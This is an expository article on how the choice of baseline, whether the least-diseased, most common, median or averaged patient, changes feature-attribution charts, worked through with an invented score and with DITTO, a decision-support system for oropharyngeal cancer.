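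For head and neck cancer, the larger obstacle is that a healthy person has no T category and no tumour site. Models that diagnose schizophrenia or dementia are trained on healthy people as well as patients, so a healthy reference resembles some of their training data. DITTO's training data contain only people with throat tumours, so predicting whether a healthy person needs chemotherapy would require it to extrapolate. A developer could still use healthy values for measures such as age-adjusted blood pressure and kidney function, and T1 N0 for the cancer. The default patient would then have a small tumour and no other health problems, and such a patient may be hard to find in a real cohort.

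## The most common value as default: the typical patient

Tumour site has no lowest value, so even a default patient with the least disease needs some other rule for choosing the site. The most common value, or mode, is the natural choice, because a developer can find it by counting and doesn't have to decide which part of the throat is the least serious place for a tumour. Setting the other variables to their mode, median or mean in the same way gives a typical patient.

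Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) use a rule of this kind in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*. Their method looks for altered versions of a case that keep or change the model's classification. To do this, it needs a "base value" for each feature, one that carries no signal. They prefer users to supply these values. When users can't, Dhurandhar and colleagues take the median of each numerical feature and the mode of each categorical one, because they consider common values the least interesting and expect rare ones to surprise people. They point out that most people in a set of health records probably don't have cancer, so a record of cancer should stand out.

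Clinicians also know typical patients well. An oncologist who sees T2 N2 patients every week can judge whether the model's output for one is sensible before she reads the bars. That is harder for a T1 N0 patient if she rarely sees one. The model's output is probably also more reliable for a typical patient, because its training data contain many patients with each of the default values.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used a typical patient as the baseline for integrated gradients in a study with 39 nurses and physicians. Their model predicts whether a patient on a hospital ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and the baseline was the median of 100 randomly chosen training records. They compared attributions with other kinds of explanation but not with attributions from another baseline, so the study doesn't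 show whether the median was a good choice.

### Explaining an event by what was unusual

People tend to explain an event by pointing to whatever was unusual about it. Tim Miller's review of research on explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals are the better explanation, since every shuttle launches in oxygen and most don't have faulty seals.

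Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, give an account of what counts as unusual. (This is Dale Miller, a psychologist.) An event brings alternatives to mind, some more readily than others. If $A(v)$ is how readily the value $v$ of some attribute comes to mind, then

$$\text{normality of } v = \frac{A(v)}{\max_u A(u)}$$

so the value that comes to mind most readily has a normality of 1. Someone who asks why an event happened has usually found it surprising, and wants to know what made the difference between it and a more normal alternative. For that reason, they argue, "a cause cannot be a default value". Nobody says that oxygen caused a fire unless there was some reason to expect its absence.

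If the values that come to mind most readily are the ones a clinician sees most often, then none of the typical patient's values can be causes. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values give those values an attribution of zero when the typical patient is the baseline, so on this point both methods match the way people explain things.

*Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) reached a similar view in the same year. The leading models at the time held that people attribute an effect to whatever varies with it. Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people look for an "abnormal condition", and that facts about other people and occasions matter because they provide cases for comparison. In their two experiments, participants' knowledge of the world affected how informative they found such facts, and this predicted which causes they named. Later experiments in *Attribution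 in conversational context* supported the same criterion.

Cheng and Novick (1991) offer a rival account, in which people identify causes by how the effect varies with a factor within a "focal set", the set of events that the context implies. People don't count oxygen as a cause because it is present in every event in the set. The two accounts give the same answer for oxygen but could differ for lymph nodes. If 40% of a clinic's patients are N2, that may well be the most common category, but the model's output still varies with the N category between patients, so N2 could be a cause on Cheng and Novick's account.

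None of this research asked clinicians to explain a model's output. A replication with 684 participants, *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018), supported one of norm theory's predictions, that people associate more regret with a bad outcome after exceptional behaviour than after routine behaviour. But judging regret is quite different from choosing which of a patient's features to put in a chart.

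Kahneman and Miller also warn that values other than the default can be common. People explain odd driving by saying that the driver is young, elderly or female. None of these is rare, but the default driver appears to be a middle-aged man. Similarly, an oncologist may think of clear lymph nodes as normal even if N2 is the most common category among her patients. She can then cite N2 as a cause, and the argument from abnormality supports N0 as the default, which is also the default under the lowest-value rule. So the argument supports the typical patient only if "normal" means normal for the clinic rather than for a human body. The psychological research doesn't establish which meaning a clinician has in mind, and the meaning may differ between variables.

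Any default that a developer fixes in advance has the further problem that it stays the same whichever patient the model is assessing. Kahneman and Miller argue that people construct a norm after an event, from whatever the event brings to mind. A patient whose cancer has come back, for example, will remind a doctor of other patients with recurrences.

### The running example from T2 N2

Suppose that T2 and N2 are the most common categories at a hospital. In the invented score, the default patient then has $t' = 1$ and $n' = 2$, with an output of $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7$. For the T3 N2 patient, the attributions are

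$$\text{T category: } (2 - 1)(0.2 + 0.05 \times 2) = 0.3 \qquad \text{N category: } (2 - 2)(0.2 + 0.05 \times 1) = 0$$

The chart starts at 0.7, the T category adds 0.3, and the chart ends at 1.0 with no bar for the nodes. When the default was T1 N0, the T and N categories added 0.4 each. The model and the patient are the same, but nodal disease, which was tied with the T category as the leading reason for chemotherapy, no longer counts as a reason.

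Both charts are correct. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) quotes Miller's review as saying that explanations always have the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that didn't happen. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) interprets attributions this way, as explaining the output for one input in contrast to the output for another. The first chart explains why the patient scores 1.0 rather than 0.2, the score of a patient with very little disease. The second explains why she scores 1.0 rather than 0.7, the score of the hospital's usual patient. Her nodes aren't part of the second explanation because the usual patient is also N2.

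Kahneman and Miller discuss a medical case of the same kind, from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. A man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife blames the parsnips, because she is comparing that day with other days when he had the ulcer but felt fine. His doctor blames the ulcer, because he is comparing the man with other people. The wife and the doctor could accept each other's answers if they said what they were comparing.

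An experiment with nurses, which Kahneman and Miller also describe, suggests that stating the comparison can be enough to keep people from assuming different ones. When researchers asked nursing students and graduates why they had gone into nursing, the students tended to mention the profession and the graduates their own qualities. The difference vanished once the question specified the comparison, for example "rather than some other profession". A waterfall chart that prints the default patient's values next to its starting point would similarly specify the comparison.

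Without that, a clinician could easily conclude from the second chart that the nodes don't matter to the model, even though this patient would score 0.4 instead of 1.0 with clear nodes.

The typical patient has an advantage as the default when the score is low. A T1 N0 patient scores 0.2, and with T1 N0 as the default she gets an empty chart. With T2 N2 as the default, the chart starts at 0.7, the small tumour lowers it by 0.2 and the clear nodes by 0.3. This gives a doctor two usable reasons why the model scores her need for chemotherapy low.

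### When the usual cause is the reason for treatment

Now the T2 N2 patients get an empty chart. They score 0.7, the same as the default patient. If the hospital gives chemotherapy to everyone who scores above 0.5, these most typical patients will get it, but their charts will show no reason for it.

The mode matches more patients than any other default value, which makes the charts short. Short charts are an advantage if the common value is uninteresting, but a serious drawback if that value is the main reason for treatment.

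The health-records example from Dhurandhar and colleagues shows that when the most common value is the default, the default depends on the population. Cancer stands out among all of a hospital's patients because it is unusual, but in a cancer clinic, where everyone has it, the same rule makes it the least interesting value.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) describes the philosopher Germund Hesslow's distinction between an event's determining causes, which are all the conditions that contribute to it, and its explanatory causes, which are the few that people select because they explain it well. With a T2 N2 default, N2 is still a determining cause of the score but no longer an explanatory one. A clinician needs to know which kind of cause the chart shows.

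Using many baselines reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Merrick and Taly consider a model that recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant meets two conditions. In their data, 90% of applicants meet the first condition and half meet the second. For an applicant who meets both, the Shapley values averaged over all applicants are 0.05 for the first condition and 0.45 for the second. The model treats the two conditions identically, so the difference comes entirely from how common they are.

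How much this matters depends on who is reading. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites evidence that people ask for explanations mainly when something looks abnormal. An experienced oncologist who opens the chart only when a recommendation surprises her already knows that N2 disease is a common reason for chemotherapy, so she loses little if the chart omits it. A patient who asks why she needs chemotherapy probably doesn't know that. Someone checking the model for errors would especially want to see how it treats N2, because a mistake there would affect more patients than a mistake about any other category.

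### One model at two hospitals

The typical patient varies between hospitals, unlike the lowest T and N categories. Suppose a second hospital uses the same model but sees patients earlier in their illness, so its most common categories are T2 and N0. The table shows the T3 N2 patient's chart at both hospitals, with the T1 N0 default for comparison.

| | T1 N0 (lowest values) | T2 N2 (first hospital) | T2 N0 (second hospital) |
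|---|---|---|---|
| Chart starts at | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| T category | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| N category | +0.4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Chart ends at | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The tumour is the only reason given for chemotherapy at the first hospital, while the nodes are by far the larger reason at the second. If a patient transfers between them, her disease and score stay the same but the reasons change. Even the tumour bar changes, from 0.3 to 0.2, because the two default patients have different nodes.

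A default patient built from the most common values can differ between hospitals. Haug and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline based on the data distribution at hand, and no single baseline performed best in all their experiments. A doctor's idea of a usual patient is also local, so a local default is the most likely to match it. However, readers can't compare charts from different hospitals without first checking the defaults. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinical researchers, gives a related warning against using attributions to compare individual patients across subgroups.

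The developer could instead take the typical patient from the training data and supply the same default to every hospital. Charts would then be consistent across hospitals, but the default patient would not be typical at some of them, which defeats much of the purpose of using a typical patient.

The default can also change at a single hospital if the developer recalculates it, for example after a new screening programme brings in more patients with early tumours. If two values are nearly tied, as they are for the N category in DITTO's data, a few new patients could change the mode and therefore every patient's explanation.

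### Mode, median and mean

For a continuous variable, "typical" can mean at least three things, and they can be far apart when the variable is skewed. Smoking history is an example. Doctors measure it in pack-years, the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years. Suppose that nine patients have 0, 0, 0, 10, 15, 20, 40, 50 and 90 pack-years, and that each pack-year adds 0.01 to a score. The patient with 20 pack-years gets one of these bars:

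| Default | Pack-years | Bar for smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0 | +0.20 |
| Median | 15 | +0.05 |
| Mean | 25 | −0.05 |

The same smoking history can count as a substantial reason for treatment, a minor one, or a slight reason against it, depending on the default patient. With the mean as the default, six of the nine patients get a negative bar for smoking because three heavy smokers pull the mean above the other six patients' values.

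Like the minimum, the mean is vulnerable to typing errors. If someone types 900 instead of 90 for the heaviest smoker, the mean rises from 25 to 115, and the bar for the patient with 20 pack-years becomes −0.95. The mode and the median don't change. Dhurandhar and colleagues prefer the median partly because it resists such errors. They also like that it is 0 for a sparse feature (one that is zero for most people). In the example, only a third of the patients never smoked, so the median patient is a smoker.

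The mode works well for variables with only a few possible values, but exact values of a continuous variable seldom repeat. If a laboratory reports cholesterol to one decimal place, two patients who happen to share a result could determine the default for everyone, and rounding to whole numbers might change it. Pack-years have a clear mode only because people who never smoked all have exactly 0. Since 0 is also the lowest value, the mode and the minimum give the same default for this variable, and two thirds of the patients don't resemble the "typical" patient.

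The median is a safer default than the mean or the mode for most continuous variables. It also suits ordinal variables such as T category, because the median of an odd number of T categories is always a T category, whereas a doctor cannot assign a mean of 2.3. Only the mode is available for tumour site.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on readers of only one of these three, the mean. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from one maternal health dataset and four datasets on fraud, credit and income. Compared with no explanation, attributions from a mean baseline raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by about half (odds ratio 1.49) but had no reliable effect on accuracy (1.05, standard error 0.21). Participants were much less likely than average to rate attributions from an all-zero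 baseline as clear. This is only weak evidence against the lowest-value rule, because in most of these datasets a row of zeros probably describes an impossible person rather than a healthy one.

A default built from averages can be just as unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean lies on or near the data but "can still be highly atypical". They give the example of averaging a large collection of photographs, which produces a uniform grey image. Similarly, if half of a clinic's patients never smoked and the other half have 50 pack-years, the average is 25 pack-years, which matches none of the patients. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn clinical readers that the "average" patient in the data may not represent typical clinical cases. Their own demonstration uses 1,189 records from five hospital systems, so its average patient may not be typical of any one system.

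The warning appears in a discussion of SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, whose charts usually start from the average output over many patients. In the example given there, the average risk is 10%, age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4, current medications subtract 1, and the patient ends at 15%. The 10% is an average of patients' risks, which equals the risk of an average patient for a linear model but not in general. The same discussion equates the two when it describes another patient's risk as lower than that of the "average" patient. In the invented score, a T1 N0 patient and a T3 N2 patient have an average output of 0.6, while T2 N1, the patient halfway between them, scores 0.5.

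## The mixed rule used in DITTO, a decision-support system for head and neck cancer

DITTO helps oncologists decide what treatment to add to planned radiotherapy for people with cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth. Its default patient has the lowest value of most ordinal variables, like the patient with the least disease, and the most common value of each categorical variable, like the typical patient.

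Wentzel and colleagues reduce that choice to three yes-or-no decisions: whether to give chemotherapy before radiotherapy (induction chemotherapy), whether to give it during radiotherapy (concurrent chemotherapy), and whether to surgically remove lymph nodes from the neck afterwards (neck dissection). For each decision, a neural network uses the patient's features, the earlier decisions and the tumour's response to them to produce a confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the patient should have the treatment.

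The network has two versions, and the oncologist picks one. The imitation version predicts what a physician would do. Wentzel and colleagues trained it on decisions that physicians had made at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The optimal version looks for the decisions that minimise

$$L = w_{\text{tox}} \sum_{z} w_z\, P(z = 1) + w_s \sum_{o} \frac{w_o}{\tilde{T}(o)}$$

Here $P(z = 1)$ is the predicted probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as needing a feeding tube, and $\tilde{T}(o)$ is the predicted median time until an event such as death or the return of the cancer. The $w$'s are weights that the user sets. A treatment therefore scores well if it makes side effects unlikely and delays the bad events.

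The two versions can give very different advice. *Optimal Treatment Selection in Sequential Systemic and Locoregional Therapy* (Tardini, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system that the same group built from the same hospital's records. Physicians gave concurrent chemotherapy to 410 of the 536 patients in those records, or 76%, but DITTO's optimal version recommends it in 10.8% of cases. The optimal version usually recommends induction chemotherapy followed by radiotherapy alone, which Wentzel and colleagues acknowledge contradicts standard practice.

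The waterfall chart can explain either version. Its bars are integrated gradients, with the most positive at the top. Features that move the confidence by less than one percentage point are combined into a single bar called "other". Since the versions are different functions, the same default patient gives them different starting points and bars. A long tumour bar for the imitation version means physicians tend to treat such tumours differently from the default patient's. For the optimal version, it means the network predicts a different balance of benefits and side effects.

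### The reasons for mixing

Wentzel and colleagues assign the default patient "the lowest possible rating for most ordinal attributes", such as tumour staging and disease response. Gender, ethnicity, age, the tumour's site within the throat and the radiation dose to the main tumour take their most common values. The developers say clinicians found this most intuitive. They used integrated gradients because the method satisfies completeness, which they found made the attributions easier to reason about with their clinicians.

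This is weak evidence for the mixed rule. Three research oncologists helped set the system's requirements, and 11 physicians later tried a version of it in a workshop. Wentzel and colleagues do not report how many of them commented on the default patient, or whether they saw a chart that started from a different one. The clinicians may have preferred this default to several others, or they may just not have objected to it.

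A better argument for the rule comes from the clinical guidelines that Tardini and colleagues used to check their system. Under those guidelines, eligible patients with a T3 or T4 tumour, or with any spread to the lymph nodes, must have chemotherapy before or during radiotherapy. A T1 N0 patient meets neither condition, so a chart that starts from her shows how the real patient's disease goes beyond a case in which the guidelines don't require chemotherapy. A chart that starts from the typical patient can't show this, because 516 of the 536 patients had spread to the nodes and so already met one of the conditions.

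The argument doesn't apply to the categorical variables, to age or to dose. No part of the throat and no age represents the absence of a reason to treat. The developers give these variables their most common values, so the default patient is ordinary for the hospital except that his disease is at its earliest stage. He is male because most of the patients are. He is a reasonable person to compare with, and an oncologist can describe him in a sentence.

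The drawback of the mixed rule is that bars in the same chart can mean different things. The bar for the T category compares the patient's tumour with the least severe category, while the bar for the tumour's site compares it with the most common site. In the records, 266 patients had a tumour at the base of the tongue and 223 had one in the tonsil. Physicians gave concurrent chemotherapy to 80% of the first group and 72% of the second (both figures are calculated from the appendix table in Wentzel and colleagues). If the imitation version has learned this difference, a patient with a tonsil tumour gets a negative bar for its site, and a patient with a tumour at the base of the tongue gets none. If 22 of the patients with base-of-tongue tumours had had tonsil tumours instead, the tonsil would be the default. A tumour at the base of the tongue would then get a positive bar for its site and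 a tonsil tumour would get none, even if the network stayed the same.

An oncologist who learns from the staging bars that a missing bar means "as mild as possible" would misread a missing site bar. The colours don't help her, because they show the size and direction of an effect but not the kind of comparison. The lowest-value rule can sometimes guarantee a one-sided chart, but this guarantee is lost under the mixed rule because a departure from the majority can move the output either way. In one of DITTO's case studies, a large bar compared the patient's race with the majority value.

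The rule works badly for disease response. DITTO records a patient's disease as stable before the decision about concurrent chemotherapy if she has had no induction chemotherapy, which is the case for 342 of the 536 patients. "Stable" lies between the ends of a scale that runs from progressive disease to complete response, so a default patient with the "lowest possible rating" differs from all 342. If the software follows the rule as written, their charts can include a bar for the tumour's response to a treatment they never had. Using the most common value as the default would avoid this, even though the variable is ordinal.

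### Conflicting descriptions of the default patient

All this assumes that the paper's account of the method is accurate, but the paper also gives other, conflicting descriptions of the default patient.

When Wentzel and colleagues explain the chart, they set both continuous and ordinal variables to their lowest values. Age and dose are continuous, so the default patient would have the lowest age and dose in the records. In the description of the method, which the appendix repeats word for word, age and dose instead take their most common values.

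This could reverse the bar for age. Suppose that the network's confidence in concurrent chemotherapy falls steadily with age and that the most common age is about 60. A 50-year-old then gets a positive bar if the default is the most common age, but a negative bar if it is the youngest patient's age. The most common age also needs a definition. DITTO's input form offers age in ranges, because clinicians tend to think of it that way, so the default may come from the most common range.

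The lowest dose would be an odd default. Average doses in the eight treatment-sequence groups range from 66.9 to 69.5 gray. A patient with a much lower dose may have stopped treatment early, in which case every other patient's chart would show a comparison with someone who didn't finish.

The caption of a sample chart describes the starting point as the "default (median) patient", which implies a single rule instead of two. A median can't apply to the tumour's site, so the caption must be imprecise at best.

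Finally, the input form opens with the average value of each feature and has a button that loads "the default patient features". A form can reasonably start from different values than an explanation does, but because both sets of values share a name, a clinician who presses the button and sees an average patient will probably assume the chart starts from the same patient.

The developers may have changed the default between prototypes and left old descriptions in place. The description of the method is the most likely to be right because it is the most detailed, appears twice, and agrees with the explanation of the chart on staging and categorical variables. This judgement is based on how people write papers, not on evidence about the software.

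### Three default patients from the same records

The appendix to the DITTO paper makes it possible to see how much the disagreement matters. Its table divides 536 patients by treatment sequence and gives the percentage of each group with each characteristic. Multiplying the percentages by the group sizes and adding up gives these counts, with the number of patients who share the default value in brackets:

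| | Lowest | Most common | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| T category | T1 (115) | T2 (219) | T2 (219) |
| N category | N0 (20) | N2 (250) | N1 (249) |
| AJCC stage | I (186) | IV (205) | III (64) |
| Pathological grade | 1 (6) | 3 (274) | 3 (274) |
| Smoking | never (218) | never (218) | former (203) |

The remaining counts are 116 for T3, 86 for T4 and 17 for N3. The 20 patients without a listed N category are presumably N0, since Tardini and colleagues report 20 N0 patients. Their other totals match these, except that they list two patients with no T category and two with no AJCC stage, whom the DITTO table appears to count as T1 and stage IV. Elsewhere, the DITTO paper gives the cohort size as 526 instead of 536.

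No variable has the same value in all three columns. Never having smoked is both the lowest level and the most common one, so under either of those rules the default patient never smoked, and a real patient who never smoked gets no bar for smoking. The median patient is a former smoker, so under the median rule a patient who never smoked could get one.

The rules can produce very different defaults for AJCC stage. The most common stage is IV, the most advanced, so a "typical" patient would be at the opposite end of the scale from one with the least disease. Even the median is fragile, since it would fall between II and III if the two patients whose stage is missing were excluded.

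The lowest-value rule works poorly for pathological grade, which describes how abnormal the cancer cells look, because only six patients had grade 1. Physicians gave concurrent chemotherapy to five of them (83%) and to 210 of the 274 patients with grade 3 (77%). If a network reproduced those rates, grade 3 would count against chemotherapy by about 7 percentage points. If one more of the six had gone without chemotherapy, the grade 1 rate would have been 67%, and grade 3 would have counted in favour by 10 points. A real network would probably extrapolate from the higher grades rather than follow six patients so closely, but then the starting point of every chart would depend on that extrapolation.

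Wentzel and colleagues apply the lowest-value rule to "most" ordinal variables without naming the exceptions. Grade would be a sensible one.

### Whether a T2 tumour is a reason for chemotherapy

The T category matters most for the decision about concurrent chemotherapy. The table shows how often physicians gave this chemotherapy and how their rates differ from the rates for the two possible defaults.

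| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 115 | 219 | 116 | 86 |
| Had concurrent chemotherapy | 56 (49%) | 165 (75%) | 105 (91%) | 84 (98%) |
| Compared with T1 | 0 | +27 points | +42 points | +49 points |
| Compared with T2 | −27 points | 0 | +15 points | +22 points |

If a model used only the T category and its outputs were these rates, then by completeness the last two rows would be its bars. DITTO's bars will differ because its network also uses the N category, the AJCC stage and other features that tend to be worse in patients with larger tumours, and the credit is divided among them. The table also does not cover the optimal version, whose recommendations are very different from the physicians' decisions.

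The T category of a T2 patient counts substantially towards chemotherapy if the default is T1, but not at all if the default is T2. The choice of default therefore determines whether tumour size appears in the explanation for the 219 T2 patients, the largest group in the cohort.

The T1 default is more helpful to an oncologist explaining to a T2 patient why she needs chemotherapy, because physicians treated T2 patients much more often than T1 patients. As in the invented score, the typical patient is the better default when the model's confidence is low. In DITTO's second case study, for example, the network recommended against concurrent chemotherapy, and the clinician agreed that low staging and light smoking usually mean a patient doesn't need it. A chart that starts from the lowest values has no bars for low staging or light smoking, so the clinician has to supply that reason from her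 own knowledge.

For T3 and T4 patients, the choice of default affects the size of the bar but not its direction. In the one-feature model, a T3 tumour contributes 42 points when the default is the lowest value and 15 when it is the most common value. If another feature contributes 20 points under both defaults, the tumour is the leading reason only when the default is the lowest value.

### One patient and the N category

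The most common N category is N2, with 250 patients, followed by N1 with 249. If doctors had recorded one of the N2 patients as N1, N1 would have been the most common.

In the invented score from the earlier sections, the T3 N2 patient scores 1.0. With T2 N2 as the default patient, the chart starts at 0.7, the T category adds 0.3 and the N category adds nothing. Changing the default to T2 N1 gives $t' = 1$ and $n' = 1$, with an output of $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5$. The attributions are then

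$$\text{T category: } (2 - 1)(0.2 + 0.05 \times 1) = 0.25 \qquad \text{N category: } (2 - 1)(0.2 + 0.05 \times 1) = 0.25$$

Changing one other person's record has raised the bar for this patient's nodes from zero to 0.25. The bar for her tumour has fallen to the same height, because it also depends on the default patient's nodes.

The real records suggest that the effect would be largest for induction chemotherapy:

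| | N0 | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20 | 249 | 250 | 17 |
| Had induction chemotherapy | 0 (0%) | 51 (20%) | 130 (52%) | 13 (76%) |
| Had concurrent chemotherapy | 15 (75%) | 178 (71%) | 202 (81%) | 15 (88%) |

If a model used only the N category and reproduced the rates for induction chemotherapy, an N2 patient's bar would be about 32 points with N1 as the default and zero with N2 as the default. The N1 and N2 groups differ in size by one patient.

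A developer who used only the training records might not see that N1 and N2 are almost equally common. Tardini and colleagues randomly divided the 536 patients into 402 for training and 134 for testing. N2 was more common in the training group, by 194 to 181, while N1 was more common in the test group, by 68 to 56. Wentzel and colleagues divided the patients differently, into 389 and 147, so either category could be the most common in their training group. The ten-patient difference between the paper's two cohort sizes could also change which category is most common.

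The median is N1, but by nearly as small a margin. When the 536 patients are ordered by severity, the middle two are numbers 268 and 269, and exactly 269 patients are N0 or N1.

DITTO's stated rule avoids this problem because the lowest N category is always N0, regardless of how many patients have it or what records are added. This is a strong argument for using the lowest value for the staging variables if a hospital wants to keep its chart consistent over the years.

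The data give N0 weak support as a starting point. The rates of concurrent chemotherapy are slightly higher for N0 than for N1, so in a model that used only the N category, moving from N0 to N1 would count against chemotherapy. The N0 rates are probably higher because many of the 20 N0 patients had large tumours. Under the guidelines, a patient with clear nodes needs chemotherapy only if the tumour is T3 or T4, and 15 of the 20 had chemotherapy during radiotherapy. A network that also uses the T category can correct for this, but it has few patients with clear nodes and a small tumour to learn from, which is how DITTO's default patient is staged.

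### Which default the software uses

Besides the N category, DITTO's inputs include 14 yes-or-no variables, each recording whether the lymph nodes in one region of the neck contain cancer. In the second case study, the patient had cancer in level II, the most commonly affected region, and this increased the network's confidence in concurrent chemotherapy. Since a feature that matches the default gets no bar, the default patient's level II nodes must have been clear. It seems likely that more than half of the cohort had cancer there, because 516 patients had some spread to the nodes. If so, the default for level II was neither the most common value nor the median, but it fits a default patient with the least disease.

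The other clue is the "low" pathological grade in the first case study. It makes most sense as a reason against chemotherapy if the default patient had a higher grade, such as grade 3. Together, the clues fit a rule that uses the lowest value for the nodes but not for grade. But "low" may only be the group's description of the patient, and a grade 2 patient could also get a negative bar if the default were grade 1.

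Published code would answer the question, but there seems to be none for DITTO itself. Wentzel and colleagues provide a preprint and supplementary material on their conference page. Tardini and colleagues published code for the 2022 system, which was designed to choose treatments and simulate their results. *A Generative Patient Digital Twin for Sequential Treatment of Oropharyngeal Squamous Carcinomas* (Yu, Hirpara and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group, is about generating artificial patients and predicting their outcomes, not explaining recommendations. Wentzel's 2025 dissertation, *Visual Computing Design for Explainable, Spatially-aware Machine Learning*, is more likely to contain a fuller description.

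Anyone with access to the running program could work out the default patient's values without the code. They could enter a patient and run the program once for each T category, keeping everything else fixed. The category at which the tumour bar disappears is probably the default patient's. Repeating this with a few patients who have different nodes and ages would help confirm it, because a bar can also be zero by coincidence and the chart hides any effect below one point in "other". Once all the default values are known, entering them together should produce a chart with no bars, and the network's recommendation should equal the confidence at which every other patient's chart begins. A quicker way to check whether the form and the chart use the same default patient would be to press the button that loads the form's default patient and run the program.

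## Alternatives to a single fixed default patient

The lowest-value rule, the most-common-value rule and DITTO's mixture of the two each produce one default patient, with whom every patient is compared. This can look arbitrary, especially when one record can decide whether the default is N1 or N2, as in DITTO's cohort. Some researchers therefore compare each patient with many others, and some construct a separate reference for each patient.

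A developer can't avoid the choice by leaving the baseline out. In a linear model, multiplying each coefficient by the patient's value gives an attribution, $b_i x_i$, without specifying a reference patient. Chen (2022) points out in *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* that this still compares the patient's value with zero.

### Averaging over a background set

A background set is a group of patients who take turns as the baseline. The software computes the attributions once for each of them and averages the results:

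$$A_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} \phi_i(x, x')$$

Here $D$ is the background set of $|D|$ patients, and $\phi_i(x, x')$ is the attribution to feature $i$ with $x'$ as the baseline. If $\phi$ is integrated gradients, the method is called expected gradients, and $D$ usually comes from the training data. If $\phi$ is the baseline Shapley value, the average is one common form of SHAP. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) derives this result for the form that fills in missing features from the background set regardless of the patient's other features.

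Completeness still holds, but the chart now starts from the model's average output over the background set. If the set is a random sample, the bars show how the model's output for the patient differs from its output for a patient drawn at random.

Take the T3 N2 patient from the invented score, and a background set with equal numbers of T2 N1 and T2 N2 patients:

| | T2 N1 alone | T2 N2 alone | Average |
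|---|---|---|---|
| Chart starts at | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| T category | +0.25 | +0.3 | +0.275 |
| N category | +0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Chart ends at | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The N category contributes to the explanation again, with a bar half as long as the one it gets when the default is T2 N1. If the background set is the whole cohort, the near-tie between N1 and N2 hardly matters. Suppose the invented score ran on DITTO's 536 patients and their T and N categories were unrelated. The chart would start at 0.679, the T category would add 0.186 and the N category would add 0.135. Moving one patient from N2 to N1 would change the N bar by less than 0.001. When the default was the most common category, the same move switched it from N2 to N1 and raised the N bar from zero to 0.25.

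It is tempting to save work by averaging the patients first and using the result as a single baseline. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, did this, and Chen and colleagues argue that it is the wrong approach for nonlinear models. In the invented score, the two calculations differ by a term that is easy to write down. For the T3 N2 patient, the averaged attribution to the T category is

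$$(2 - \bar t)(0.2 + 0.05\,\bar n) - 0.05\,\mathrm{Cov}(t', n')$$

where $\bar t$ and $\bar n$ are the background set's averages. The first part is the attribution from the average patient. The second depends on whether background patients with larger tumours also have more spread to the nodes. If the set consists of one T1 N0 patient and one T3 N2 patient, the covariance is 1. The averaged chart starts at 0.6 and gives each category 0.2. The average patient is T2 N1, whose chart starts at 0.5 and gives each category 0.25.

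With a varied background set, a feature's attribution rarely drops to zero just because the patient matches one reference. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that classifies small photographs. With an all-black baseline, black pixels received very little credit, even where they looked important for recognising the object. Averaging attributions over 1,000 random training images as baselines gave dark pixels a large share of the credit. Chen and colleagues judged importance by eye, but their result is what we would expect from the algebra.

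A bar can still vanish because the comparisons cancel out. A T2 N1 patient scores 0.5. Her T category gets +0.2 compared with a T1 N1 patient and −0.2 compared with a T3 N1 patient. If those two patients are the background set, her chart starts and ends at 0.5 and has no bars, even though her T category explains the whole difference between her score and each of theirs.

The extra computation is usually manageable. With 1,000 reference patients and 20 to 300 points on each line, integrated gradients needs between 20,000 and 300,000 gradients per patient, which is not much for a small clinical network. Random sampling may cause more trouble. Haug and colleagues classify such baselines as "stochastic" because a new sample can give a new baseline. Unless the hospital keeps the sample fixed, a patient's explanation could change slightly from one run to the next.

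Conditional Shapley values are a version of SHAP that accounts for the relationships between features. They use the model's expected output given the features already switched, so a patient's N2 disease changes the tumour values that the calculation averages over. Chen found that for linear models, conditional values spread credit among statistically related features, while the ordinary averages stay closer to the model's formula. A clinician using conditional values could therefore see the tumour receive credit for an effect that the model actually assigns to the nodes.

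### Choosing whom to compare with

The background set can be a subgroup instead of the whole population. In the preprint *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on data from NHANES I, an American health survey, to predict whether a person would die within 15 years. They explained its output for a 74-year-old man twice, once with a background set of 1,000 people from the whole training set and once with 1,000 men over 60.

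When the man was compared with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When he was compared with older men, his sex received no attribution, his age received less, and his physical activity received much more. Chen and colleagues suggest that activity may matter especially to survival in old age, which would mean that the model's output changes more steeply with activity at older ages. But activity's attribution would also grow if the man's activity differed more from that of other older men than from that of the general population, and the chart doesn't separate these two possible causes.

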